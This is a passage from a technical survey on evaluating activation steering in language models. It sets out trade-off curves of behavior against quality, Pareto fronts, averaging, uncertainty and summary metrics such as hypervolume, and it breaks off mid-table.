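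That calculation assumes that a training run takes no longer than testing one factor. At their reported speed for Gemma-2-2B, training on the three tuning concepts takes at least 4.5 minutes. Wu, Yu and colleagues report under 5 minutes of generation to evaluate a concept, which suggests that one tuning run takes about as long as the entire search for one vector. But the grid that Bao and colleagues list for the Gemma models has only 192 combinations, so joint training would start to save time somewhere below 200 vectors. It makes sense for a benchmark of 500 concepts, but someone who needs three vectors would finish sooner by searching for each coefficient.

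The tuning concepts are gambling, biochemical compounds, and names and places in legal contexts. They partly overlap the test concepts, but a bigger worry is how typical they are. Wu, Yu and colleagues picked them from ten candidates because their scores followed the average most closely across factors. Settings that suit them may not suit unusual concepts, and there is no later search to correct the coefficient for those concepts.

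The adaptive methods still have a global setting. In MERA it is the limit c, which researchers set by cross-validation. In DSAS it is λ, which Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues vary from 0 to 10. A value of λ that worked without the gate usually won't work with it, because the gate weakens the average push. If the classifier is no better than chance and the gate stays at 0.5, the gate halves the strength, so λ would have to double to give the same push as ordinary steering. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues nevertheless describe DSAS as falling back to ordinary steering in this case.

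The gate also has its own settings. DSAS reduces activations to five dimensions before fitting the classifier, and can skip layers where the classifier's accuracy is below a threshold, which was 0 for toxicity and 0.75 for bananas. *Dr. No* (2026), which steers models that read images to decline unanswerable questions, calibrates both the threshold at which its gate opens and how sharply it opens, and can add a minimum strength for all inputs. Such methods avoid a compromise between prompts that need different pushes, since one value of λ or c can produce a strong push on one prompt and almost none on another.

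None of these methods can determine how much damage is acceptable. Bao and colleagues tested the effect of reducing their learned coefficients after training. At the full coefficient, language-modeling vectors on Gemma-2-9B cut accuracy on a small set of arithmetic problems from 93.0% to 8.6%. Accuracy was 32.4% at 80% of the coefficient and 75.2% at 50%. But the overall steering score, measured on prompts that told the model to avoid the concept, fell from 0.791 at the full coefficient to 0.328 at 80% and 0.124 at 50%. The coefficient was trained to reproduce example responses, which don't show how much arithmetic accuracy a user is willing to lose. A user who needs the model to do arithmetic would have to adjust the coefficient again.

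## Plotting behavior against quality over the whole sweep

Publishing the scores at every coefficient lets readers decide how much damage is acceptable. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026), by contrast, tested a commercial tool, Goodfire's Auto Steer, only at the vendor's recommended strength, and found severe trade-offs between behavior and capability. A lower strength might have changed behavior with less damage to capability, as the paper acknowledges, but readers can't tell from results at a single strength.

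### One point per coefficient

A trade-off curve has quality on the horizontal axis and behavior on the vertical axis, with one operating point for each coefficient α. The researcher joins the points in order of α and labels each with its value. The line starts at the lower right with the unsteered model, where quality is high and the concept is rare. As α increases, the line climbs and moves left, and it may fall once the text breaks down. Better results lie up and to the right, unless an axis shows a measure where lower is better, such as toxicity or perplexity.

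The alternative is to plot each score separately against α. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) steers models toward different moral concerns, plots the change in each concern's questionnaire score against steering strength, and adds MMLU accuracy as a dashed line. A reader can see from such a plot where behavior starts to change and where accuracy starts to fall, but can't compare methods whose coefficients have different units. A trade-off curve avoids this problem because changing the units relabels the points without moving them.

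Some plots called trade-off curves show behavior and quality separately against α. Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026) use the name in *Steering Without Breaking* for a row of behavior plots above a row of perplexity plots. They steer diffusion language models, which start from corrupted text and refine all positions in parallel over many steps. Their adaptive schedule steers hardest at the steps where an attribute such as sentiment is forming, whereas a constant schedule steers equally at every step. The adaptive schedule multiplies α by a weight between 0 and 1, so at the same α it never pushes harder than the constant one and usually pushes less. Its quality was equal or better in 97.5% of comparisons at matched α, but a weaker push would tend to preserve quality better anyway.

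The α labels on a trade-off curve are still useful because they show how precisely a user has to set α. Two methods can trace the same curve even if one is in its best region only for α between 1 and 1.1 and the other for α between 1 and 10. Zhou and colleagues measured this sensitivity by using one α for all seven combinations of attributes in each model. Compared with tuning α for each combination, this lowered the average behavior score by 0.2 to 1.2 percentage points with the adaptive schedule and by 1.4 to 9.2 with the constant one.

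When a method has two settings, a sweep over both gives a cloud of points, so the plot needs several lines, each labeled with the setting it holds fixed. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026), for example, separates the angle of a steered activation from its length. Changing the length at a fixed angle leaves the paper's concept score unchanged, but at high strengths a modest increase in length can reduce perplexity substantially.

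### Dominance and crossing curves

One operating point dominates another if it is at least as good on both scores and better on at least one:

b₁ ≥ b₂ and q₁ ≥ q₂, with at least one of the two strict

where b is behavior and q is quality. The Pareto front is the set of points that no other point dominates. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026), which treats the choice of settings in general, notes that a user can discard everything off the front without losing anything. This is true only if the plotted scores cover everything the user cares about.

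In the invented sweep from the section on selection rules, Method A's line rises steeply and then flattens. Method B's line starts below it, crosses it at a quality of 0.70 and continues higher. Method A is better for a user who needs quality above 0.70, and Method B for one who can accept less, so the choice of rule could decide which method ranks higher.

The sweep has nine distinct operating points, counting the unsteered model once, and seven of them are on the Pareto front. A at α = 0.5 dominates B at α = 0.5 (quality 0.85 against 0.80, behavior 0.50 against 0.40), and B at α = 0.75 dominates A at α = 1. Most of the front is of little use to someone with a particular quality level in mind. For example, B at α = 1 has a quality of only 0.20, but it is on the front because no other point has a behavior score as high as 0.90.

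If one method's curve lies above another's at every quality level, the upper method is better under any sensible rule, as long as the grid of strengths is fine enough. When the curves cross, a study should report where they cross and which side of the crossing matters for the intended use.

### What published curves show

In AxBench, Wu and colleagues plot the average concept rating against the average instruction rating for eight steering methods, with one plot for each of the four combinations of model and layer. The instruction rating fell steadily for every method as the factor increased. In the earlier layers, the concept rating rose and then fell, so factors past the peak are dominated, scoring worse than the peak on both ratings. In the later layers, the concept rating mostly kept rising, so even very large factors can stay on the front. A point on the front can still represent text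 that nobody would want, because the concept judge ignores grammar.

ReFT-r1, which trains a single direction both to detect the concept and to steer the model toward it, had the highest concept rating at any given instruction rating in all four plots. Its lead over the other steering methods therefore doesn't depend on how a user weighs those two ratings. The plots leave out fluency, but the overall score includes it, and ReFT-r1 also had the highest average overall score of the eight methods.

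The curves of Xenos and colleagues cross on some tasks. On the emotion task, their method CCS lies above difference-in-means and PCA at every quality level on all three models. On the personality task, Linear-AcT rises above CCS in a narrow band where the text is almost perfect and the effect is moderate. On AxBench, it also does so over a short high-fluency range on every model. Linear-AcT may therefore suit a user who can't tolerate any loss of fluency, even though CCS reaches much higher concept ratings.

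A curve can also settle comparisons that single points can't. When Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues added their DSAS gate to difference-in-means on Qwen 2.5 1.5B, toxicity at the selected strength fell, but MMLU accuracy also fell, from 60.0% to 59.8%, so neither point was better on both measures. In their plots of the whole sweep, however, the gated versions had higher accuracy and lower perplexity at any given toxicity level.

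How much MMLU accuracy a model loses under steering can depend heavily on the trait. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) steers Llama-3.3-70B with methods including StTP and SwFC. StTP lost about 4 points of MMLU accuracy when steering toward compassion and about 16 when steering toward honesty. The paper's explanation is that ordinary tokens fall on the dishonest side of the method's decision boundary, so it steers text that needs no correction. SwFC fell below 25% accuracy at high coefficients in one setting. Guessing among four options scores 25%, so if a plot uses MMLU to measure quality, measured quality can stop falling near that value while the text continues to get worse.

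### Averaging over concepts

A benchmark with many concepts has to combine their curves into one. The usual method averages both scores over all concepts at each α. The other takes each concept's behavior score at a fixed quality and averages those scores. The two methods can give considerably different results, even when every concept has the same trade-off.

Suppose two concepts follow exactly the same curve, but the second needs twice the coefficient to reach any point on it.

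| α | First concept: behavior, quality | Second concept: behavior, quality | Average: behavior, quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0.60, 0.90 | 0.20, 0.97 | 0.40, 0.935 |
| 2 | 0.70, 0.20 | 0.60, 0.90 | 0.65, 0.55 |

At a quality of 0.90, both concepts have a behavior score of 0.60, so averaging at equal quality gives 0.60. Averaging at equal α gives only about 0.42 at that quality, interpolating between the points at α = 1 and α = 2. At α = 1 the second concept has barely started to respond, and at α = 2 the first has already collapsed.

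Averaging at equal α reflects what happens when a user sets one coefficient for every concept, whereas averaging at equal quality reflects tuning the coefficient for each concept. This difference is why the ranking of PCA and difference-in-means reverses on the emotion task. AxBench mixes the two, averaging all concepts at each factor in its plots but using a separate factor for each concept in its table of overall scores.

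Averaging at equal quality has two problems. Each concept's curve may be based on only ten responses per coefficient, so the value read from it is noisy. Some concepts may also never reach the chosen quality, for instance when the unsteered model is already below it, and dropping them changes the set being averaged. A study with enough data could plot both averages. A wide gap between them would mean that concepts need different coefficients and that it is worth tuning one for each concept.

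### Joining points and ending the line

A straight line between two measured points represents coefficients that nobody tested. The true curve may bulge above the line or sag below it. However, a user can reach any point on the line, at least on average, by steering some prompts with one coefficient and the rest with the other. If half the prompts get α = 0.5 and half get α = 0.75, both average scores land midway between the two points. (Perplexity is an exception, because it is the exponential of an average.)

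Suppose quality is 0.9 at one coefficient and 0.1 at the next. The midpoint of the line between them has a quality of 0.5, but there may be no single coefficient that produces text of middling quality. The 0.5 could mean fluent text half the time and gibberish the other half, which doesn't help a user who needs every response to be readable.

An interpolated line can also pass above a point that no measured point dominates. In the invented sweep, A at α = 0.75 is on the front, but B's interpolated line passes above it. Running B at α = 0.7 would show whether B beats A at the same quality.

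Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, steers a model to ask a particular kind of question about a topic, such as one about causes or alternatives, without naming the kind in the prompt. A judge gives fluency and question form a single rating from 0 to 5. The plot of behavior against α joins only the points rated above 4.0 and shows the others as separate markers, so that no line runs through collapsed text. The same convention would suit a trade-off plot, since it keeps the failures visible without suggesting a smooth path between them.

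Other studies leave out strengths that degrade the output too much. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues clip their plots once perplexity has risen by 3 points. This limit is somewhat looser in relative terms for Qwen 2.5 7B, where it is a rise of about 28%, than for Gemma 2 2B, where it is about 20%. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest ending the search at the largest strength before clear degeneration, such as when the output no longer depends on the prompt.

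*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares 23 methods on two Gemma-2 models and ends each curve where the concept score peaks. If quality keeps falling after the peak, the omitted points are all dominated and the front is unchanged. But readers can't see how quickly a method fails when α is slightly too large. The paper also leaves out methods whose concept score never reaches 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 2. This makes the plot easier to read, but readers should know which methods are missing because they failed.

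### Choosing the quality axis

Changing the quality measure can change which points are on the front. The table shows Zhou and colleagues' results for LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter diffusion model, at each method's selected operating point. The behavior score is a classifier's confidence that the text has the target attribute, averaged over sentiment, topic and style. A judge model rates fluency from 1 to 5.

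| Method | Behavior (%) | Perplexity (lower is better) | Fluency (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 35.1 | 7.1 | 3.56 |
| Constant schedule | 95.0 | 35.2 | 2.56 |
| Steering within a fixed interval | 91.6 | 5.1 | 2.64 |
| Adaptive schedule | 84.8 | 5.5 | 2.97 |
| Difference-in-means | 52.8 | 6.7 | 3.41 |
| Linear probe | 44.9 | 7.7 | 3.55 |
| PCA | 41.7 | 8.0 | 3.54 |
| Prompting | 63.6 | 8.2 | 3.15 |

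With perplexity as the quality score, steering within a fixed interval dominates every other row except the constant schedule. It even dominates the unsteered model, which would mean that steering improved the text. With fluency as the quality score, all eight rows except PCA are on the front. Zhou and colleagues explain that strong steering makes LLaDA repeat itself, and repeated text has low perplexity because it is easy to predict. On the other three models, perplexity and the fluency rating agreed well, with absolute correlations of 0.77 to 0.88. On LLaDA the correlation was only 0.21 and had the wrong sign, so Zhou and colleagues used fluency to select the coefficient there.

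It helps to check the curves with a second set of measures. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) replaced its judge model with a sentiment classifier for behavior and the steered text's likelihood under the same language model for fluency. Its method still extended the front of difference-in-means for both positive and negative sentiment. But repetitive text can score well on likelihood, as it can on perplexity, so these curves alone couldn't rule out repetition.

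Fluency ratings have a different limitation, which is that they don't measure whether a response addresses the prompt. For AxBench, Xenos and colleagues put only fluency on the quality axis. In one of their samples, the prompt is a math problem about quarterly profits and the concept is accountability. The Linear-AcT response does not address the problem and instead discusses individual actions and collective responsibility. The judge gave it 2 for fluency, 1 for concept and 0 for instruction relevance. Such a response counts as full quality on their plot, which may contribute to Linear-AcT's lead in the high-fluency region. Plotting the instruction rating as well would test this.

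A plot that combines two quality ratings on one axis can show their mean or their minimum. If fluency is 95 and adherence to the task is 55, the mean is 75 and the minimum is 55. For the emotion and personality plots, Xenos and colleagues describe the axis as the mean in the text and as the minimum in the captions. The minimum is closer to their selection rule, which requires both ratings to pass the floor.

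The measured quality also depends on the judge. In a study with 23 human raters, Xenos and colleagues found that human and judge fluency ratings of individual responses had a correlation of only 0.19, compared with 0.55 for concept and for instruction relevance. The humans gave 77% of responses the top fluency rating, and their fluency ratings averaged 0.33 points higher than the judge's. Five methods ranked in the same order on the combined score with either set of ratings, but with human ratings the curves would bunch together at the high-quality end, where small differences are hard to measure.

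### Uncertainty on both axes

Each operating point has sampling error in both scores, and a vertical error bar shows only half of it. When a reader compares two methods at the same quality, an error in quality also matters because it shifts the curve sideways. If s is the steepness of the curve, meaning how much behavior rises for each unit of quality lost, the variance of the behavior score read at a fixed quality is roughly

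σ_b² + s²σ_q² + 2sρσ_bσ_q

where σ_b and σ_q are the standard errors of the two scores and ρ is the correlation between their errors.

Suppose 50 prompts give a behavior rate of 0.60, with a standard error of 0.069. Their quality scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, so the standard error of mean quality is 0.042. On the steep part of B's curve, s is 1.6. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the behavior rate at a fixed quality is about 0.097, or 40% larger than the vertical error bar. If responses with more of the concept tend to be less fluent, the errors partly cancel. With ρ = −0.5, the standard error is about 0.069, the same as the vertical error bar.

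Resampling is an easy way to account for the correlation. The researcher draws a new set of prompts at random from the existing ones, with replacement, then recomputes both scores at every coefficient and redraws the whole curve. Repeating this a thousand times gives a band around the line. Two methods tested on the same prompts should share each resampled set, so that an unusually easy prompt affects both. For a benchmark average, the researcher should resample concepts too.

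Noise near a plateau can make two comparisons of the same curves appear to conflict. The adaptive schedule of Zhou and colleagues had better quality than the constant one in 82.2% of comparisons at matched behavior, but more behavior in only 46.7% of comparisons at matched quality. If both curves sloped steadily over the same range, these percentages should be similar, because a curve that lies to the right of another also lies above it. They probably differ because behavior levels off. On the flat part, both schedules have nearly the same behavior score over a wide range of quality, so small errors determine which is higher.

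### Fronts built from lucky points

A plot of every point in a sweep has no selection bias, but a front does, because it selects points by their measured scores. Suppose 14 settings all have a true behavior and quality of 0.60, measured with independent errors and a standard error of 0.05 on each axis. On average, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/14 ≈ 3.3 of them will be on the measured front, and the highest behavior and quality scores will each average about 0.685. A front always slopes downward, so the result looks like a trade-off curve even though all 14 settings have the same true scores.

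This risk is limited in a sweep of one coefficient, because most of its points differ clearly. It grows when a researcher pools layers, vectors and coefficients and draws the front through the best of several hundred test results.

In *Mind the Gap*, Feurer, Eggensperger and colleagues (2022) studied the problem in general machine learning. They tuned a random forest classifier to predict credit risk and built a Pareto front for precision and recall on validation data. On the test data, some settings from that front dominated others. Dropping the dominated settings makes the method look too good, because a user with only the validation scores might have chosen one of them. It also favors methods that submit as many settings as possible, because the best ones are then selected using the test data.

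They solve this by drawing two fronts from the settings chosen on validation data. The optimistic front keeps the settings that no other chosen setting dominates on the test data. The pessimistic front keeps those that don't dominate any other chosen setting. If one method's pessimistic front dominates another's optimistic front, the result doesn't depend on which of these settings a user picks. A wide gap between a method's two fronts means its validation scores predicted its test scores poorly.

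A steering study can do the same by finding the front on the selection set and plotting those coefficients' scores on the test set, including any that are dominated there. If it has few prompts, it can rotate which ones are used for selection and which for testing. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* does this for a single coefficient, choosing it on four of five groups of sentence openings and scoring it on the fifth. A study could choose a whole front the same way.

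### Where prompting belongs

A prompt has no coefficient, so it would be a single point on the plot. Wu and colleagues leave prompting off their plot, although it has both ratings needed to plot it. Their plot therefore shows that ReFT-r1 is the best of the steering methods, but not whether its curve passes above or below the point for prompting.

Yang and colleagues compared steering with prompting on two models. On both, no steering method had a higher concept score than their main prompting baseline without also having greater side effects, which they average over several measures. So no steering point lies above and to the right of the prompting point. Prompting doesn't necessarily dominate every steering point, because a strongly steered model may show more of the concept with greater side effects, and a weakly steered one may show less of both. The result also depends on how they average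 the side effects, so a user who cares only about mathematics might rank the methods differently.

Using several prompts of different strengths would show a range of results for prompting too. Yang and colleagues test both a fixed instruction and a short text that a language model writes for each concept. A researcher could add a prompt that asks for a passing mention of the concept and one that demands it in every sentence. The plot should show each prompt as a separate marker, because no continuous setting connects one wording to the next.

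Morise tests its own steering method on Llama 3.1 8B, and the results show the possible outcomes. Behavior is the share of responses that a judge assigns to the intended kind of question, and quality is the rating for fluency and form.

| Kind of question | Steering: behavior, quality | Prompting: behavior, quality | Which dominates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes | 0.440, 4.72 | 0.855, 4.77 | Prompting |
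| Evidence | 0.850, 4.72 | 0.545, 4.08 | Steering |
| Alternatives | 0.895, 4.60 | 0.770, 4.08 | Steering |
| Scope | 0.495, 4.63 | 0.375, 4.89 | Neither |
| Consequences | 0.970, 4.57 | 0.950, 4.79 | Neither |

Each steering point is the highest behavior score in the sweep with a quality of at least 4.5. The points were chosen on the same 200 topics used to compute the scores, so they are somewhat optimistic. Prompting didn't have to meet the quality minimum, and twice its quality is below 4.5. In the last two rows, a smaller coefficient might have dominated the prompt. For questions about consequences, that coefficient would need a quality of at least 4.79 while keeping behavior above 0.950. The table can't rule this out because it has only one steering point per row, but the full curve for each kind of question could.

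## Summarizing a trade-off curve in one number

AxBench covers eight steering methods, 500 concepts and four combinations of model and layer, which makes 16,000 trade-off curves. Nobody can compare that many by eye, so a large study has to reduce each curve to one number. Researchers have used slopes, areas, ratios and scores at fixed quality levels, and these can rank the same two methods in opposite orders.

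The invented sweep from the section on selection rules shows how. At α = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, Method A has behavior scores of 0, 0.30, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.65, and quality scores of 1, 0.95, 0.85, 0.60 and 0.30. Method B has behavior scores of 0, 0.10, 0.40, 0.80 and 0.90, and quality scores of 1, 0.98, 0.80, 0.55 and 0.20.

### The slope of a fitted line

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, use multiple-choice questions where one answer shows the behavior and the other doesn't. Their behavior score m is the logit of the first answer minus the logit of the second. They average m over all questions at seven coefficients, from −1.5 to 1.5 in steps of 0.5, and fit a straight line to the averages. They call the slope of this line steerability. Because the coefficients are symmetric around zero, the slope simplifies to

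s = [1.5·(m(1.5) − m(−1.5)) + (m(1) − m(−1)) + 0.5·(m(0.5) − m(−0.5))] / 7

The unsteered score m(0) doesn't appear in this formula, and any change that is the same in both directions cancels. This matters for the results in *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026), where a judge model rated open-ended answers from 0 to 4 under negative steering, no steering and positive steering. For hallucination, the average ratings were about 2.08, 1.86 and 2.08. A line fitted to these points has a slope of zero, although steering in either direction increased hallucination. For refusal, the ratings were 2.25, 2.62 and 2.51. With the three conditions placed at −1, 0 and 1, the slope is +0.13, yet positive steering made the model refuse slightly less than it did without steering.

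The slope also doesn't depend on where the curve starts. If the average m is −6 without steering and the slope is 1, m is still −4.5 at a coefficient of 1.5. The model then gives the intended answer about 1% of the time, so the vector has almost no visible effect despite its respectable steerability score.

Averaging over questions also hides the differences between them. The slope of the averaged curve is the average of the questions' slopes. If 55% of questions have a slope of 2 and 45% have a slope of −1, the average is 0.65, the same as if every question had a slope of 0.65. Tan and colleagues call questions with a negative slope anti-steerable. They found a wide range of slopes, including negative ones, for every behavior they tested, and in several of their 40 datasets almost half the questions were anti-steerable. Part of the variation came from the answer format. Some vectors worked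 better when the intended answer was labeled "A" and others when it was labeled "B", although the training examples were balanced between the two.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a master's thesis on 36 such datasets, keeps the slope as a measure of effect size but reports the share of anti-steerable examples separately. Together, the two numbers would distinguish the cases above. The share is also crude, since it counts a slope of −0.01 the same as a slope of −3.

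The slope depends on the units and range of α. In the invented sweep, a line fitted from 0 to 1 has a slope of 0.64 for A and 1.00 for B, so B looks more steerable. A line fitted from 0 to 0.5 has a slope of 1.00 for A and 0.80 for B, so A looks more steerable. The units can also depend on which other behaviors are in the study. Panickssery and colleagues rescale each vector to the average length of all the vectors they compare. If adding one behavior with a long vector raises that average from 8 to 10, every other slope rises by about 25%. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) criticizes this dependence and proposes a different scale. Its method finds the interval where behavior rises steadily, about −0.6 to 0.5 for a trait called power, and relabels the ends as −1 and 1. A slope on the new scale is roughly half the total rise in behavior over that interval.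 It doesn't depend on the vector's length, but it also doesn't show how large a push is needed to produce the rise.

### Area under behavior plotted against α

An area uses the whole curve without assuming that it is straight. With straight lines between neighboring points, it is

area = Σ (αᵢ₊₁ − αᵢ)·(bᵢ + bᵢ₊₁)/2

where bᵢ is the behavior score at αᵢ. Dividing by the width of the range gives the average behavior over the sweep.

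Whether A or B has the larger area depends on where the grid ends. From α = 0 to 1, the area is 0.431 for A and 0.438 for B. From 0 to 0.5, it is 0.138 for A and 0.075 for B. A leads on the shorter grid because it responds earlier, but B overtakes it between 0.5 and 1, where B's behavior score rises to 0.90.

Rescaling a vector has a similar effect. If B's vector were half as long, B would produce the same outputs, each at twice the coefficient. Its area from 0 to 1 would then be 0.15 instead of 0.438. Extending the grid to 2, to cover the same outputs as before, would give 0.875.

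Extending the grid can also add area for unusable text. Suppose that between α = 1 and 1.5 both methods produce gibberish, but the judge's behavior scores stay at 0.65 and 0.90. The areas grow to 0.756 and 0.888, and B's lead increases from 0.006 to 0.131. Judges sometimes give incoherent text high behavior scores. Hundia and colleagues show a response at α = 10 that contains the words "you want to hear what you're ready to tell me", which their judge rated 0 for fluency but +3 for corrigibility on a scale from −5 to 5. They filter on fluency for this reason. On their grid of 0, 1, 2, 3, 5 and 10, the interval from 5 to 10 is half the width of the plot, so without the filter, text like this would strongly affect the area.

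Few steering studies report an area of any kind. One exception, *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026), tests whether a coefficient chosen in ordinary chat works the same way when the model runs as an agent that calls tools over several turns. An earlier paper by Pinto summarized the difference as a gain, the effect of steering in the agent divided by its effect in chat, and computed it both from a single coefficient and from areas over all coefficients. The new paper applies both formulas to the same outputs from Llama-3.1-8B. Steering seems weaker in the agent by the ratio of areas (0.966) but stronger by the ratio at the largest coefficient (1.108), and both confidence intervals exclude 1.

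The two ratios disagree because the curves have different shapes. The agent needs a larger coefficient than chat to reach half of the full effect (5.85 compared with 4.84), which reduces the area under its curve, but its effect is larger at the top of the coefficient grid. In all five cases that Pinto could score, the gain was above 1 at some coefficients and below 1 at others.

Raw areas can't be compared between models, because the largest coefficients in Pinto's sweeps range from 13 to 4,096. Taking a ratio of areas within one model at least cancels the units of α.

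Pinto proposes reporting the midpoint of a fitted S-curve instead, which is the coefficient that produces half of the full effect. The agent's midpoint was 62% of the chat midpoint on Gemma-3-12B and 63% in one of the Qwen2.5-7B experiments, although the two models' raw coefficients differ by a factor of about 70. Midpoints are easier to compare between models, but they leave out the curve's height and the quality of the text. The fit can also fail, as in one OLMo experiment where the agent's response was 0.995 at a coefficient of 30 and −0.005 at 43, after the text had broken down. The fitted curve put the agent's midpoint 20.4 above the chat midpoint, while the midpoint read directly from the data was 3.6 below it. Pinto excluded that case.

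### Area under behavior plotted against quality

With quality on the horizontal axis, the units of α no longer matter, but the area under each curve depends on where the curve ends. A's lowest quality is 0.30, and the area under its curve is 0.373. B's lowest quality is 0.20, and its area is 0.494, of which about 0.089 lies between 0.20 and 0.30, where A has no points.

Hypervolume avoids this problem by measuring the region that the points dominate. A researcher picks a reference point r with low behavior and low quality, draws a rectangle from r to each operating point, and measures the total area that the rectangles cover, counting overlaps once:

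HV = area of the union of all rectangles from r to (qᵢ, bᵢ)

With more than two scores, the rectangles become boxes and the area becomes a volume, which is why the measure is called hypervolume. Dominated points add nothing, so extending a sweep to strengths that produce gibberish doesn't change the hypervolume unless the behavior score rises. Another advantage, described in *Pareto Set Learning for Neural Multi-objective Combinatorial Optimization* (2022), is that a set of points that dominates another always has a larger hypervolume. This isn't guaranteed for an area over α.

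In the invented sweep, with r at the origin, A's rectangles form a staircase with an area of

0.30·0.65 + 0.30·0.60 + 0.25·0.50 + 0.10·0.30 = 0.530

and B's staircase has an area of 0.578. The table shows how these values change with the reference point and with the scale of the quality score.

| Reference quality | Reference behavior | Quality score | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | As measured | 0.530 | 0.578 |
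| −0.1 | −0.1 | As measured | 0.705 | 0.778 |
| 0.2 | 0 | As measured | 0.400 | 0.398 |
| 0.8 | 0 | As measured | 0.055 | 0.018 |
| 0 | 0 | Squared | 0.456 | 0.413 |

Quality floors help explain the reversal between the first and fourth rows. For a user who requires quality of at least f, the best available behavior score is the height of the staircase at f. The hypervolume from the origin is therefore the average best score for users whose floors are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Counting only quality above 0.8 restricts the average to users with floors above 0.8, who get an average behavior score of 0.055/0.2 = 0.275 from A and 0.09 from B.

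Starting from the origin gives heavy weight to users who would accept almost any loss of quality. The methods are practically tied above a quality of 0.2, so B's lead comes entirely from qualities between 0 and 0.2. Neither method has a point inside that range, and B gains there only because its most extreme point, at a quality of 0.20, has a behavior score of 0.90.

The usual advice on reference points increases this effect. *Multi-Objective Covariance Matrix Adaptation MAP-Annealing* (2025), a paper on optimization algorithms, notes that researchers usually place the reference slightly below the worst possible value on every score. This makes extreme solutions count, which suits an algorithm meant to explore the whole front. In steering, the most extreme solutions often produce gibberish. A more suitable reference would combine the lowest quality the application can accept with the unsteered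 behavior score, so a method gets no credit for behavior the model already showed.

The last row of the table shows that hypervolume depends on the scale of the quality score. Squaring every quality score doesn't change the order of the points or which ones are on the front, but it puts A ahead. Switching from perplexity to its logarithm is a similar change.

Hypervolume also depends on how finely spaced the tested strengths are. If the true curves follow the straight lines between the measured points, a very fine grid would raise A's hypervolume from 0.530 to 0.568 and B's from 0.578 to 0.674. Testing only A on a fine grid would shrink B's lead from 0.048 to 0.010.

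Published steering studies seem to report hypervolumes even more rarely than areas over α. Yang and colleagues compare the curves of their 23 methods directly, and Xenos and colleagues plot their fronts and report scores at quality floors. Hypervolume is more common in other fields. *When Evidence is Sparse* (Baidya, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses it to compare systems that warn early when a conversation is going to fail, which trade accuracy against speed. It reports improvements of 3% to 42% over earlier stopping rules. Readers need the reference point to interpret such percentages. In the invented sweep, B's hypervolume is 9% larger than A's when measured from the origin, but 0.5% smaller when measured from a reference quality of 0.2. *APEX* (2026), a paper on training models to generate images, also cautions that the reference point affects how to interpret a hypervolume.

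### Effect per unit of perplexity

Instead of an area, von Rütte, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2024), in *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space*, use a ratio. They divide the change in how often the concept appears by the relative perplexity:

PNE(α) = (p(α) − p(0)) / (PPL(α)/PPL(0))

where p is the share of responses that show the concept and PPL is perplexity. They sweep α from strongly negative to strongly positive values and take the largest PNE minus the smallest, which they call the perplexity-normalized effect size, or PNES. Suppose positive steering raises p by 0.5 while perplexity grows by a factor of 1.25, and negative steering lowers p by 0.3 while perplexity grows by a factor of 1.5. If these are the extremes, the PNES is 0.40 + 0.20 = 0.60.

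The largest and smallest values are sensitive to noise, especially after the text has broken down. Von Rütte and colleagues therefore also fit smooth curves, assuming that p follows an S-shaped tanh and that the logarithm of perplexity grows with α². The quadratic matches theory near zero, but cross-entropy levels off at large coefficients in Taimeskhanov and colleagues' sweeps. A tanh also can't represent behavior that rises and then falls, as Bas and Novak's trait scores do.

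Dividing by perplexity fixes how much gain in behavior offsets a given amount of damage. An increase of 0.8 in p with doubled perplexity counts the same as an increase of 0.4 with unchanged perplexity. If we define quality as PPL(0)/PPL(α), the ratio becomes behavior times quality, which is the product rule for choosing a coefficient. The largest product is the area of the largest single rectangle in a hypervolume measured from the origin, so it depends on only one point of the curve.

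The best settings that von Rütte and colleagues found for each concept show how much the exchange rate matters. With perplexity below 10, steering moved p between 0.26 and 0.84 for humor on Llama-2-chat, and between 0.30 and 0.73 for appropriateness on Mistral. Humor has the wider range (0.58 compared with 0.43), so a user who only needs perplexity below 10 would call it easier to steer, but appropriateness ranks higher by PNES (0.41 compared with 0.35). The comparison is rough because the results come from different models, whose unsteered perplexities may differ.

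The ratio also depends on which text is used to measure perplexity. Von Rütte and colleagues use 128 fixed, high-quality conversations, so a model can't lower its perplexity by repeating itself. Many other studies use the steered output, where repetition can lower perplexity, as it did on LLaDA. In *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026), strongly steered Gemma-3 models also had low perplexity while producing text like "contentment contentment". If repetition halves perplexity while p rises by 0.6, the ratio is 1.2, which is higher than any vector could score without changing perplexity. Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, find that sentence length also distorts perplexity, and that the share of distinct words in a response tracks fluency ratings more closely than perplexity does.

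### Behavior at several quality floors

The simplest summary is the best behavior score at a stated quality floor, or at a few floors. In the invented sweep, scores at floors of 0.5 and 0.8 are enough to show that the ranking changes with the floor, which a single hypervolume can't show.

Raj looks for the coefficient that changes behavior most while keeping the accuracy loss on each of three benchmarks (MMLU and two others) within a limit, and reports results for limits of 1, 3 and 5 percentage points. The study does this for 56 combinations of four models, seven behaviors and two steering directions. The limit applies to the lower end of a confidence interval, so a coefficient can fail even if its measured loss is within the limit. If no coefficient qualifies, Raj keeps α = 0 and counts the gain as zero. This keeps difficult concepts in the average, while the floors of Xenos and colleagues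 can let them drop out.

Raj then tests each chosen coefficient on new questions. A coefficient passes if it still changes behavior in the intended direction and meets the accuracy limit.

| Allowed loss (percentage points) | Nonzero coefficients | Survivors | Share of nonzero | Share of all 56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
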